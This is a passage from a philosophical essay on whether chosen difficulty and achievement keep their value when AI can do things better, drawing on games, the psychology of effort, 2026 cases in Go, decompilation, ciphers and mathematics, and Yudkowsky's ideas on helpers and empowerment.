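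That seems right, and it does little to undermine the value of chosen difficulty, because most climbs have something besides hardness in their favour. Danaher and Nyholm hold that people earn no extra praise for making a task arbitrarily harder. This doesn't condemn every game. Playing golf with one eye shut to look heroic would be arbitrary, but the rule against carrying the ball is not arbitrary in that way, since without it there would be no golf. Games can also have stakes. A goalkeeper who lets in an easy goal has let down people she likes, even if nobody outside the ground hears of it.

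A related objection is that games are worth playing largely because of their benefits to the rest of life. Chess may sharpen the mind, and football keeps people fit. Ridge says that such benefits can supply the additional value that difficulty needs. In a post-instrumental world, however, a pill or an implant would provide concentration and fitness, so people would no longer need games for them. The reply is that a game needs only one source of worth, and some sources are within the game itself, such as the beauty of a chess combination. Play, which Ridge understands as unscripted activity for the fun of it, is also plausibly good for people whether or not it brings them anything else. He therefore calls games an especially resilient source of value, though he accepts that every value found in them also exists elsewhere.

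The reply is more convincing for chess than for work that abundance would turn into a game. Chess never depended on anyone needing a checkmate. If a machine could heal a broken leg at once, setting it by hand would be closer to historical re-enactment, and a patient who agreed to it would be doing so to please the doctor.

Tasioulas thinks the search for achievement in games is suspect because it is a defence of play "in the spirit of the work ethic". Pensioners playing bingo and children playing blind man's buff are not striving for much. Ridge makes a similar point about motives. Hardly any chess lovers would say they play in order to have achievements, which would sound almost narcissistic. They might well say they enjoy the challenge, and that reason holds even on days when they lose. If Tasioulas and Ridge are right, achievement may explain only a small part of why games would be worth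 playing in a world of abundance.

Another doubt is whether difficulty is real if a person can cancel it at any moment. A climber with a rescue drone hovering above her may be cold and frightened, but only for as long as she is willing to put up with it. Erspamer and Ridge find a related technical problem in Suits's theory. Suits defined efficiency as using the least of a *limited* resource. Nothing is limited in his Utopia, so no method there is less efficient than any other, and by his own definition of a game, nobody there can play one. Suits had suggested that games create their own scarcities, such as only four aces in a pack, but Erspamer and Ridge answer that this doesn't help. A supercomputer could still put a golf ball in its hole without using up any limited resource, so playing by the rules would not waste anything scarce. And because the rules define what winning at golf is, they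 cannot forbid a quicker way to win.

They suggest adopting Hurka's amendment, which replaces inefficiency with difficulty. A hole in one from a distant tee is hard to get no matter how many balls and how much time a person has. The everyday form of the doubt has a similar answer. Marathon runners can stop whenever they like, and some races have a bus to collect those who do. The bus doesn't make the running less painful, and it may make the race a harder test of will, since a tired runner has to keep deciding not to board it.

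People would still lose the chance to show the kind of endurance that shipwrecked sailors had, which depends on having no way out. A person could try to recreate the sailors' situation by ordering her machines not to rescue her, but she would be relying on a safe and benevolent system to let her die, and it is unclear whether a system that would do so is safe.

Technology that could alter the climber would threaten her achievement more than technology that could lift her off the mountain. Danaher and Nyholm borrow a definition of effort as a capacity to overcome aversive experiences. If a pill removed the aversion, she could reach the summit without effort in this sense, and Bradford's explanation of why the climb is good would be much weaker. Hurka's explanation would be less affected, because the route would have as many steps as before. Danaher and Nyholm also doubt that great effort is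 essential, since an opera by Mozart may be no less of an achievement because he found it easy to write. People who do care about effort could ban the pill as well as the helicopter, just as sports already ban doping, though a rule about how a climber feels would be harder to enforce.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, raises a different problem: nobody knows what games people in Utopia would play. He argues that people who have always had practical needs can't imagine a culture without them. Suits's own stipulations also seem to exclude most familiar games. Nobody in his Utopia can suffer harm or do wrong, which in Yorke's view excludes boxing and Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceit. The games must also not bore people who have endless time. Yorke thinks this excludes noughts and crosses, which has a known best strategy, snakes and ladders, which is pure chance,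 and eventually even chess. Nobody knows what games remain, so nobody has good reason to call playing them the ideal of existence.

Danaher has replied to most of this. He argues that boxing would do no lasting harm if medicine could repair every injury. Deceiving someone in Diplomacy is not really lying, because the game does not require players to tell the truth. People who tire of one game can move on to another. Even if a machine has completely solved a game, human players may be unable to use the solution. He adds that some very rich people already live with almost no material scarcity, so such a life is not wholly unfamiliar.

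These replies work well for shallow redundancy, in which people would be much like people now and could tell whether they were enjoying a game of cricket. Yorke has a stronger case about deep redundancy, in which people might have quite different abilities and desires. But if nobody can describe such a life well enough to judge it, that rules out condemning it as well as recommending it. Yorke keeps a modest version of Suits's idea, as an ideal to guide how people design and play games today.

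### What people's liking for effort proves

Bradford argues that people choose hobbies for their own sake, so the popularity of many difficult hobbies indicates that people value difficulty itself. Psychologists' findings about this preference make it less reliable as evidence.

People generally find mental effort unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people from 29 countries did 358 different tasks. The more effort the tasks took, the more unpleasant feelings people reported. Yet people also seek effort out. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that effort is a drawback, but that people and other animals may value a result more because it took effort, as people do with furniture they have assembled themselves. It also argues that people sometimes choose an activity, such as mountaineering,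 because it is hard.

An experiment by Aronson and Mills (1959) shows that what people go through to get something can affect how they judge it. They recruited 63 women at an American college for a discussion group about sex. Some had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter before they could join. Others read out milder words, and the rest joined without a test. All of them then listened to the same recorded discussion, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. Women who had taken the harsh test gave the discussion an average score of about 98, compared with 82 after the mild test and 80 after none. The harsh test was more embarrassing than strenuous, but later researchers have treated the experiment as a standard case of people justifying what they went through.

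People can also learn to like effort. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) gave 121 people a memory task and linked some participants' rewards to their effort, estimated from heart and circulation measurements. Everyone then chose between easier and harder maths problems, knowing there would be no more rewards. Those who had been rewarded for effort tended to choose harder problems. Five online experiments with a total of 1,457 people supported the finding. In *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning*, Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) reported that exerting more effort led people to find tasks more meaningful.

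None of this shows that effort is valuable. The women in the 1959 experiment all heard the same recording, so those who took the harsh test cannot have given higher scores because the discussion was better. They may have wanted not to have suffered embarrassment for nothing, and a climber's satisfaction at the summit could have a similar source. The findings about meaning do not settle the matter either, because effort may be only a means to a feeling of meaning, as kneading may be only a means to calm. Anyone who thinks that a pill producing the same feeling would leave something out needs a separate argument. Hurka, for example, argues that if a machine stimulated a person's brain so that she seemed to climb Everest, she would lack something good because she would not have reached any goal in the real world.

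Effort can be unpleasant and still worth making, so people's dislike of it doesn't show that it has no value. But the experiment by Clay and colleagues raises a practical worry. If people come to like effort partly because it has been rewarded in the past, children who grow up with machines that supply everything may never come to like it. They could still climb mountains or join chess clubs, but they might see no reason to.

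## What happened to pursuits in which AI overtook people

Chess gives some evidence about those children. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and within about ten years no human player had a serious chance against the best programs. People who have taken up chess since then have done so knowing they would never play as well as a machine.

Machines have since overtaken people at Go, at breaking old ciphers, at reconstructing the code of old video games and, in 2026, at much of research mathematics. These cases only partly test whether an activity keeps its worth once a machine does it better, because the people involved are still useful in other ways.

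### Chess and Go

Chess.com, the largest chess website, had 100 million registered members by the end of 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. These figures overstate the number of players, since some people have several accounts and many never come back, but they do rule out a collapse in that number. The pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in many newcomers in 2020. Chess programs may even have helped, because a beginner can now find an opponent of the right strength at any hour and learn afterwards which move lost the game.

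In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He also had a long-running dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But he told the New York Times in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game. After AlphaGo, he could no longer hope to be the best, a hope that only a handful of people ever have. Amateurs who are already weaker than thousands of other people lose much less when a program can beat them too.

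Most professional Go players kept playing after AI overtook them, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose noticeably after AlphaGo. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, which tended to be better than earlier novelties. Choi and colleagues found in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* that younger professionals improved the most. Some of the gain probably comes from memorising openings the programs often play, so it is less impressive than the averages suggest. Still, a superior machine evidently need not make people stop trying, and it can help them learn, provided that they still have to play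 without it.

### A progress bar for old video games

Hobbyists who reconstruct video games had a harder time. Programmers write a game in a language such as C, and a compiler turns this source code into machine code, the less readable instructions that a console's processor carries out. Companies rarely publish the source code and sometimes lose it. In *matching decompilation*, volunteers write new source code, one function at a time, until it compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. Other people can then study and modify the game. For example, Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* reports that a decompilation of Animal Crossing lets players take the game's calendar past 2030.

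The work used to be extremely slow. Volunteers began on Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game, in July 2020 and needed more than six years to finish its 3.88 megabytes of code. In 2024, the developer Luke Street, known as encounter, set up the website decomp.dev to track such projects. Each project had a percentage meter, which GamesRadar+ describes as ticking up as volunteers matched more of the original functions. Because matching code took people a lot of effort, the meters rewarded effort as well as results.

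AI separated the two. Software can easily check for a match, so an AI agent can keep trying until the bytes are identical. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that models from early 2026 already seemed familiar with the community's tools, but their code needed a lot of tidying and they cost too much for what they achieved. Later models, especially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were better and cheaper. Astra helped finish the Melee decompilation, and one developer quoted by PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* said it took about a day to solve problems that had taken specialists months.

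Decompiled code can be a perfect match and still be poor work. According to a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, good decompiled code should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. The meters didn't measure that, or whether the person who submitted the code understood it.

In October 2026, Street closed the site's public index and stopped accepting new projects. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports his reasons. People were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, sometimes against the wishes of the volunteers who had started them. Others raced to release rough PC versions of games that someone else had spent years decompiling. Street had built the meters to keep people motivated when every fraction of a percent took real work, but he now called the result a "hollow numbers game". He did not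 blame AI itself, which he said could help tremendously when used correctly. He refused to ban it because some projects welcomed it and others didn't, and he did not want to judge the quality of hundreds of projects by himself.

People who mainly wanted to play Melee on a modern computer have gained. A volunteer who wanted to understand the game can still study the finished code, or ignore it and work through the original herself. But she can no longer help finish the job, and a stranger can take over her current project without asking. It is unclear whether many volunteers have given up. Street's statement is one organiser's view, given only weeks after the newest models arrived, and existing projects are continuing.

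### Old ciphers

Amateur code-breakers had a similar experience that same autumn. Carter Church, an AI engineer, wanted to show what Astra could do and chose a letter in cipher that Napoleon's stepson had sent to one of the emperor's marshals in 1809. It contains about 1,300 signs, 155 of them distinct. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church supplied one prompt and one low-resolution image. Over six hours, Astra found a historian's partial key online, which nobody had connected with this letter, and used it to work out the rest.

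In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Church said he felt unbelievable satisfaction and excitement, although he had needed to learn very little about code-breaking or the period. He chose the letter and had the answer checked, but on the accounts of achievement that apply to Everest, he was much closer to the passenger who reaches the summit by helicopter than to the climber. His delight is a reason not to treat the feeling of achievement as evidence of achievement.

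Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved ciphers, checked Church's solution. He said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He was excited to have the answers but had mixed feelings about how easily they came. A fellow code-breaker had told him, "I feel useless," though one secondhand remark is weak evidence of how most of the hobbyists felt.

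People can still solve a cipher for themselves without looking at the answer, just as they do crosswords although the setter already knows the answers, but they can't be the first to read the letter. If this isn't enough for Tomokiyo's readers, part of what they enjoyed must have been adding something to history. Historians clearly benefit, because they can now read many such ciphers that they had left alone when they had more important things to do.

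### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most informative case, because many people had built their lives around it and AI overtook people in it so quickly. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* recalls that the mathematician Alain Connes called the seven Millennium Prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers" when a committee chose them in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each. As late as February 2026, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, told a worried school pupil that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

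In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In July, an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a form of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 372 open problems at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". It has since withdrawn some of the papers because of mistakes.

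On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. A month earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050.

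Alpöge did much to steer the work, though he said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He does not yet understand all of the proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that when he asked Claude to explain it in words, it produced about 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. At fifty pages a day, which is very fast for a proof, reading them would take almost fourteen years. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its discoverer did not fully understand. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released his own incomplete 900-page draft on the same day, after working on it for almost twelve years without AI.

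Mathematicians had been fairly calm in the summer. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, drew on conversations with more than twenty mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories and AI to fill in technical details. He said that as AI improved, mathematicians would redefine what counted as a technical detail, and the joy of the subject would not change. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, already used AI heavily but wanted it to develop his ideas rather than replace them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon noticed that colleagues felt less threatened by AI used as a search engine than by AI that proved theorems.

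Jacob Tsimerman, another of that week's medallists, disagreed with Deng. He was confident that AI would very soon far exceed professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and he was leaving academia to work on safety at OpenAI. He pointed out that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research mathematics, and he saw no reason to expect theory-building to be different. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, previously a prominent sceptic, soon afterwards conceded a major bet about AI's abilities. He wrote that models still couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality research but that he expected this to change before long. Expecting AI to match people did not have to mean despair, since Litt had said earlier in the year that he hoped to do the best work of his life with such tools.

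### What the mathematicians lost

Optimism was harder to find after The Drop. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, found sixteen of his own problems among those solved. He wept that night, loudly enough to wake his daughter, and said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected well over a hundred testimonies, many in the same spirit, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) retells several. People who write testimonies are likely to be more upset than people who don't, so the collection cannot show how common such distress is, but it helps show what people minded. They had at least four things to lose: being first, understanding, status and income.

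Many mathematicians minded no longer being first. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on one conjecture, making about one breakthrough a year. He compared his group's work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, and OpenAI to a company that dynamites the site, hands over the bones and leaves. Tao observed that nobody can unhear a spoiler. According to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, he had earlier been relieved that a young mathematician called Stadlmann published a result about gaps between primes days before several AI companies announced stronger ones. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, has stopped trying. He told Quanta Magazine that there was no point once AI had started to solve them (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

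AI took the top place in Go from Lee Sedol. In mathematics, it threatens an experience open to everyone in the profession, that of being the first person to know something. Even an ordinary researcher could have it by proving a small theorem that nobody else had bothered with.

Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, who says that learning mathematics is bound up for him with discovery and creation. He asks whether authors would go on writing if there were a real Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. They probably would, because almost all of its books are gibberish and finding a good one would be as hard as writing it. But *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Hampshire also imagines a case where something picks out the masterpieces and publishers take them as fast as they appear.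 Mathematicians are much closer to this second situation, in which an author could no longer claim that her book would not exist without her.

People can still discover things that are new to them. An essayist in Mint remembers a teacher asking him to make four equal triangles from six matchsticks. He was sure it was impossible until, on the way to school the next day, he thought of building a pyramid. Countless people had solved the puzzle before him, but he says that made no difference to his joy. His puzzle took only one night, though, and it would take unusual stubbornness to spend ten years on a theorem while avoiding a published proof.

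William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* is the best-known statement of why understanding matters in mathematics. He wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they fill a quota of theorems. He had learned this partly from a failure. As a young man he proved so much about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that others left the field, and advisers warned students not to enter it. Thurston had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but he came to believe that they wanted personal understanding more, and that his difficult papers had given them too little of it. He admitted that they also wanted credit for theorems of their own, which he had left them little chance to earn.

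Tao judges the Riemann proof by a similar standard. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he says mathematicians have learned almost nothing from it and compares the work to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the land barren. In a September letter, twenty-five Fields medallists had already argued that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that the real product of the work is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are its residue.

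Some of AI's results are easy to understand, however. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting in the Guardian. Mathematicians quickly understood the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which showed them they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later came an enormous advance on Hadamard matrices, certain square grids of plus and minus ones, with no indication of how anyone had reached it. In the same article, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University says that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined, and that developers train models to find answers rather than to help people understand them.

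If Kra is right about the cause, the problem may be temporary. Developers could train AI to explain, and a model that could teach the Riemann proof in a term of lectures would help mathematicians understand more than they could alone. They would still have to do the learning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at a symposium in the spring that people may be able to outsource thinking but not understanding (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). So anyone who wants only to understand should welcome such a model.

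Some mathematicians evidently want more than a clear explanation of the answer. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved less for the answer to her favourite problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it. No explanation would make up for that loss of process value. Alberto (2026) defends the struggle for a different reason, that it produces insights the finished proof does not contain, and suggests that experts would rather develop one proof fully than learn ten finished ones. If the struggle does produce such insights, its value is partly instrumental. A good enough teacher could supply those insights too, but Chu's years of thinking seem harder to replace.

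The third loss is status. Tao speaks of the end of "the age of heroes", and *Maths et IA*, in the French magazine Revue21, describes mathematicians' anxiety as partly wounded pride. A mathematician with 45 years in the profession writes in Nautilus that over the past century it attached more prestige to proofs than to understanding them, which made reputations very vulnerable once proofs became easy to produce. Tao proposes judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. This would give more status to people who "digest" proofs by simplifying them and connecting them with other work. But any status that depends on people explaining proofs better than AI would disappear if AI caught up.

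Worry about income is greatest among young mathematicians. Duminil-Copin still has his post, but Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs in October, had to rewrite a research plan that had become obsolete overnight. AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors would once have given to doctoral students. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*) that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist ever costs $100 a month. Abundance would remove the worry about income, since nobody would need a salary. Much of the distress of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about life after a singularity. It is hard to say how much, because fear for a career and grief over losing a problem to AI probably feel much the same to someone who has both.

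### Why chess may have been the easy case

Richard Borcherds, a British Fields medallist, says AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, but he expects people to continue with mathematics, as they have with chess. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and spends much of his spare time on Erdős problems, compares mathematics to the piano, which people play because they like playing, so they don't hire a machine to do it for them. He admits that he can't compete with current AI and that it deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but he enjoys making its proofs simpler and more general.

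The comparison with chess is encouraging, but the four pursuits differ in ways that matter.

| Pursuit | Can a machine finish what a person is working on? | Is there a separate league for unaided people? | Do outsiders want the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | No, every game starts afresh | Yes, with rules against computer help | Hardly |
| Decompilation | Yes | No, though some projects refuse AI | Yes, to play and modify games |
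| Old ciphers | Yes | No | Yes, to read the letters |
| Mathematics | Yes, one problem at a time | Only a recent attempt | Yes, in science and engineering |

Chess has fixed rules, and a win counts only if the player made the moves. This requirement protects games in general from shortcuts, and a program that plays a better game elsewhere does not diminish the player's win. Theorems lack this protection because once a machine has proved one, it is proved for everyone, including people who would have preferred to wait.

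Some mathematicians have tried to create a human-only league. The new Association for Human Mathematics has more than 1,000 members who pledge to do research entirely without AI, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026). But AI can still solve the problems they are working on, as if a stranger at a chess tournament could walk up to any board and announce the winning line. To keep those solutions out of their work, members would have to ignore AI's results, and deliberately ignoring known theorems means giving up part of the purpose of mathematics.

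Mathematicians are in one respect better off than code-breakers, who will run out of old letters to decipher. Every answer in mathematics suggests new questions, so a person who loses one problem to AI can move to another. This helps less if AI solves the next problem first too, though it helps more if the person, like van Doorn, is content to follow AI into new areas of mathematics and try to understand them.

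Shared projects turn out to be the most exposed to AI. Van Doorn found his collaborators, including Tao, through a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester had gathered about a thousand of Erdős's problems. Anyone with a good idea could join in, and van Doorn says it changed his life. AI companies then found that the list was an excellent test for their models. Decomp.dev and Tomokiyo's list of ciphers also attracted volunteers by setting out exactly what remained to be done, which made it easy for someone else to do it. A group that wants to keep its project for people might have to make it less public, and so less welcoming to newcomers like van Doorn.

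The evidence from chess covers nearly thirty years, but most of the evidence from the other pursuits covers only a few months. Duminil-Copin has already become more hopeful. By November he was saying that anyone would cry if their house were destroyed, but that this would not stop them from building another just as beautiful.

Chess may also look healthier than it would in a world of abundance, because few players have had to build their whole lives around it. Most have jobs and families that need them, and can treat a lost game as only a game. Mathematicians also have something to fall back on. The French mathematician Stéphane Mallat told AFP that they are luckier than the farm workers whom tractors replaced, because people who know mathematics can do an enormous number of other things (*AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable*, Vanguard, 2026). With deep redundancy, AI would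 do those other things better than people too.

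## Running one's own life beside a far more capable helper

An AI that proves a mathematician's theorem takes a project away from her but leaves her to decide what to do next. An AI helper devoted to her welfare could go further by changing how her decisions turn out. Suppose the woman with the bean patch has a helper like this. It lets her dig, sow and water as she pleases, but whenever slugs eat the seedlings, it replaces them before she wakes up. Her beans do well every year, so she thinks she is a good gardener.

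In *Free to Optimize*, one of his Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky describes two ways help like this can go wrong. It can be so strong that it cuts the link between what a person chooses and what happens to her. Or she can believe it is so reliable that she no longer feels pressure to use her own strength. The link between the gardener's choices and her crop is already broken, though she doesn't know it. If she found out, she might also stop getting up early to pick off the slugs.

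Yudkowsky thinks people have little experience of being looked after by something much more intelligent than they are. The closest case is parents and children, but parents can't predict the future or steer a child in fine detail, so they leave the child plenty to do. Even so, some parents help so much that their children never become strong. The heir to a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has things she could do, but her reasons for doing them may be too weak to motivate her.

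A helper could try to keep people from slacking by hiding its help, as the gardener's helper does. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Hurka took a similar view of the machine that makes someone think she has climbed Everest.

### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can predict how much a person will earn. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 but wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She then earns the $999,750. On a simple count, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had stayed in bed the whole time, the AI would have predicted that and given her the full $1,000,000. As long as she was going to earn less than $1,000,000, her work made no difference to how much she ended up with.

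He compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 outright and lets her keep whatever she earns. If she earns e, she ends up with the larger of e and $1,000,000 under the top-up, and with $1,000,000 + e under the flat gift.

| She earns | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
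| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet Yudkowsky concludes that it interferes less, because every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to what she has. Welfare systems face the same choice. If a government cuts a claimant's benefit by a pound for every pound she earns, she gains no money by working. Paying everyone the same basic income costs the government more, but she is still better off when she earns a wage.

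One could object that she does control the outcome in the $250 case, because once the AI has gone she could stop working and end up with only $250. Yudkowsky answers that the forecast would have included her decision to stop. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects the player to do, and philosophers disagree about whether the player's choice can matter to something the predictor has already done. But a helper could have the same effect without a forecast, by waiting until the end of the year and then making up any shortfall.

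A more serious objection is that the value of the gift seems to depend on the AI's reasoning. Yudkowsky would not mind the $250 if the AI had nothing more to give, or if it had chosen the sum without predicting the result in such detail. Yet the person would receive the same money and do the same work either way. He would also object to the flat gift if the AI had chosen it to make her total exactly $1,999,750. He accepts this consequence. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would care only about the cure, but he thinks that in running one's own life, how a result comes about also matters.

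A reader of the post suggested a better reply, that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. This is a fact about the AI's behaviour rather than its private reasoning, and it accounts for each case. An AI with only $250 to give would have left a lazy person with $250, while an AI set on exactly $1,999,750 would have made up any shortfall. People already care about such facts. A woman who learns that her father has secretly paid her firm never to sack her has reason to feel cheated, even if her work was so good that nobody considered sacking her.

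The flat gift still does not remove the other danger, and may make it worse. Someone who already has a million dollars has less use for an extra dollar, and in a world of abundance it might buy almost nothing she couldn't have anyway. Like the heir to the trust fund, she could have full control over her results and little reason to care about them.

### Better rules instead of better results

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy is predictability, an idea he takes from the law. Judges in many countries follow earlier decisions even when they think they could do better. This makes the law predictable, so people can sign contracts and make plans. Gravity is also predictable, and nobody expects it to work differently for their own aeroplane, so engineers learned how it works and used it. If a godlike AI handed out favours, he expects people would pray to it instead of learning how it works.

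Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules and otherwise leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use in shaping their own futures. One rule might be that falls never kill anyone. A climber could then take more risks, but she would still have to find the route, and a wrong turn could still keep her from reaching the summit. He presents this kind of world only as a minimum that any other proposal should match.

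Another reader doubted that such rules could be simple, because physics contains no concept of a person or a fatal fall. Something intelligent would have to apply the rules, and people might find themselves living under an alien mind. A commenter replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but other people can usually predict their decisions by thinking along the same lines. The rules only need to be simple to the people who live with them. Modern law is not simple in this sense, since nobody can know all of it. A proposal in the same discussion would set a constitutional limit requiring that one person be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

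Even a stable and simple rule can cut the link between choices and outcomes. "Everyone's income will be topped up to $1,000,000" is easy to understand, and an AI could keep to it forever. The rules must also allow different choices to lead to different results, so some people will do badly through their own mistakes.

Yudkowsky hoped for more than freedom from meddling. In *Living By Your Own Strength* (December 2008), he pointed out that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people now depend on tools they neither understand nor could make. He accepted that civilisation today needs specialists, but he thought that people with power to spare could treat life as a way of acquiring new strengths. In a later discussion of the post, one reader defended specialisation and asked whether anyone would really rather make her own tools than buy them from an expert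 and get on with her life.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that running one's own life requires self-sufficiency. A gardener who buys her spade still decides what to grow, because the toolmaker has no say in it. A helper that decides how her garden should turn out affects her control over it much more than a hundred suppliers do. The reply is weaker against the hope for new strengths, because abundance would remove much of the economic need to specialise.

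### Measuring what a person can affect

AI researchers have a measure of how much someone's actions can affect the world. Klyubin and colleagues introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about a later state of the world. If A stands for her actions and S for the later state, then

empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is how uncertain an observer would be about the later state without knowing what she did, and H(S | A) is how uncertain the observer would be after learning it. The difference is how much learning her actions reduces the observer's uncertainty. The maximum is over all the ways she might spread her choices among the available actions.

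Suppose the gardener can sow any one of eight crops, and each reliably comes up. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, a neighbour would need three yes-or-no questions to find out what will be in the bed in August. Her choice fully determines the answer, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the helper fills the bed with beans whatever she sows, only one outcome is possible, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Chance reduces empowerment too. With two crops and reliable seed, she has 1 bit. If one packet in ten of each kind contained the other crop, she would have about 0.53 bits, and if half did, she would have none.

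The measure supports Yudkowsky's judgement about the gifts. If eight levels of effort lead to eight different earnings below $1,000,000, her final wealth can carry 3 bits of information about her effort with the flat gift and 0 with the top-up. But if we count her tiredness or what she learned at work as part of the later state, her effort also makes a difference with the top-up.

Empowerment does not measure whether the options are worth having. Choosing among eight similar toothpastes scores 3 bits, while choosing whether to leave a bad marriage scores only 1. The measure also leaves out where a person's preferences come from, so a gardener whose assistant shapes her wishes can lose autonomy without losing any empowerment.

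Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that the measure isn't tied to people's ability to reach goals, assumes unlimited rationality, and doesn't cover more than one person. For example, someone facing eight unlabelled buttons has 3 bits of empowerment, although she has no idea which to press. They instead estimate how likely she would be to reach each goal she might have, with a discount for delay. They then raise each estimate to a power (they suggest 2), add the results and take the logarithm. Eight goals that she is certain to reach still give 3 bits. If she has only an even chance of reaching each one, the sum is 8 × ¼ = 2, which gives 1 bit. When they combine the scores of many people, they give most weight to those with the least power.

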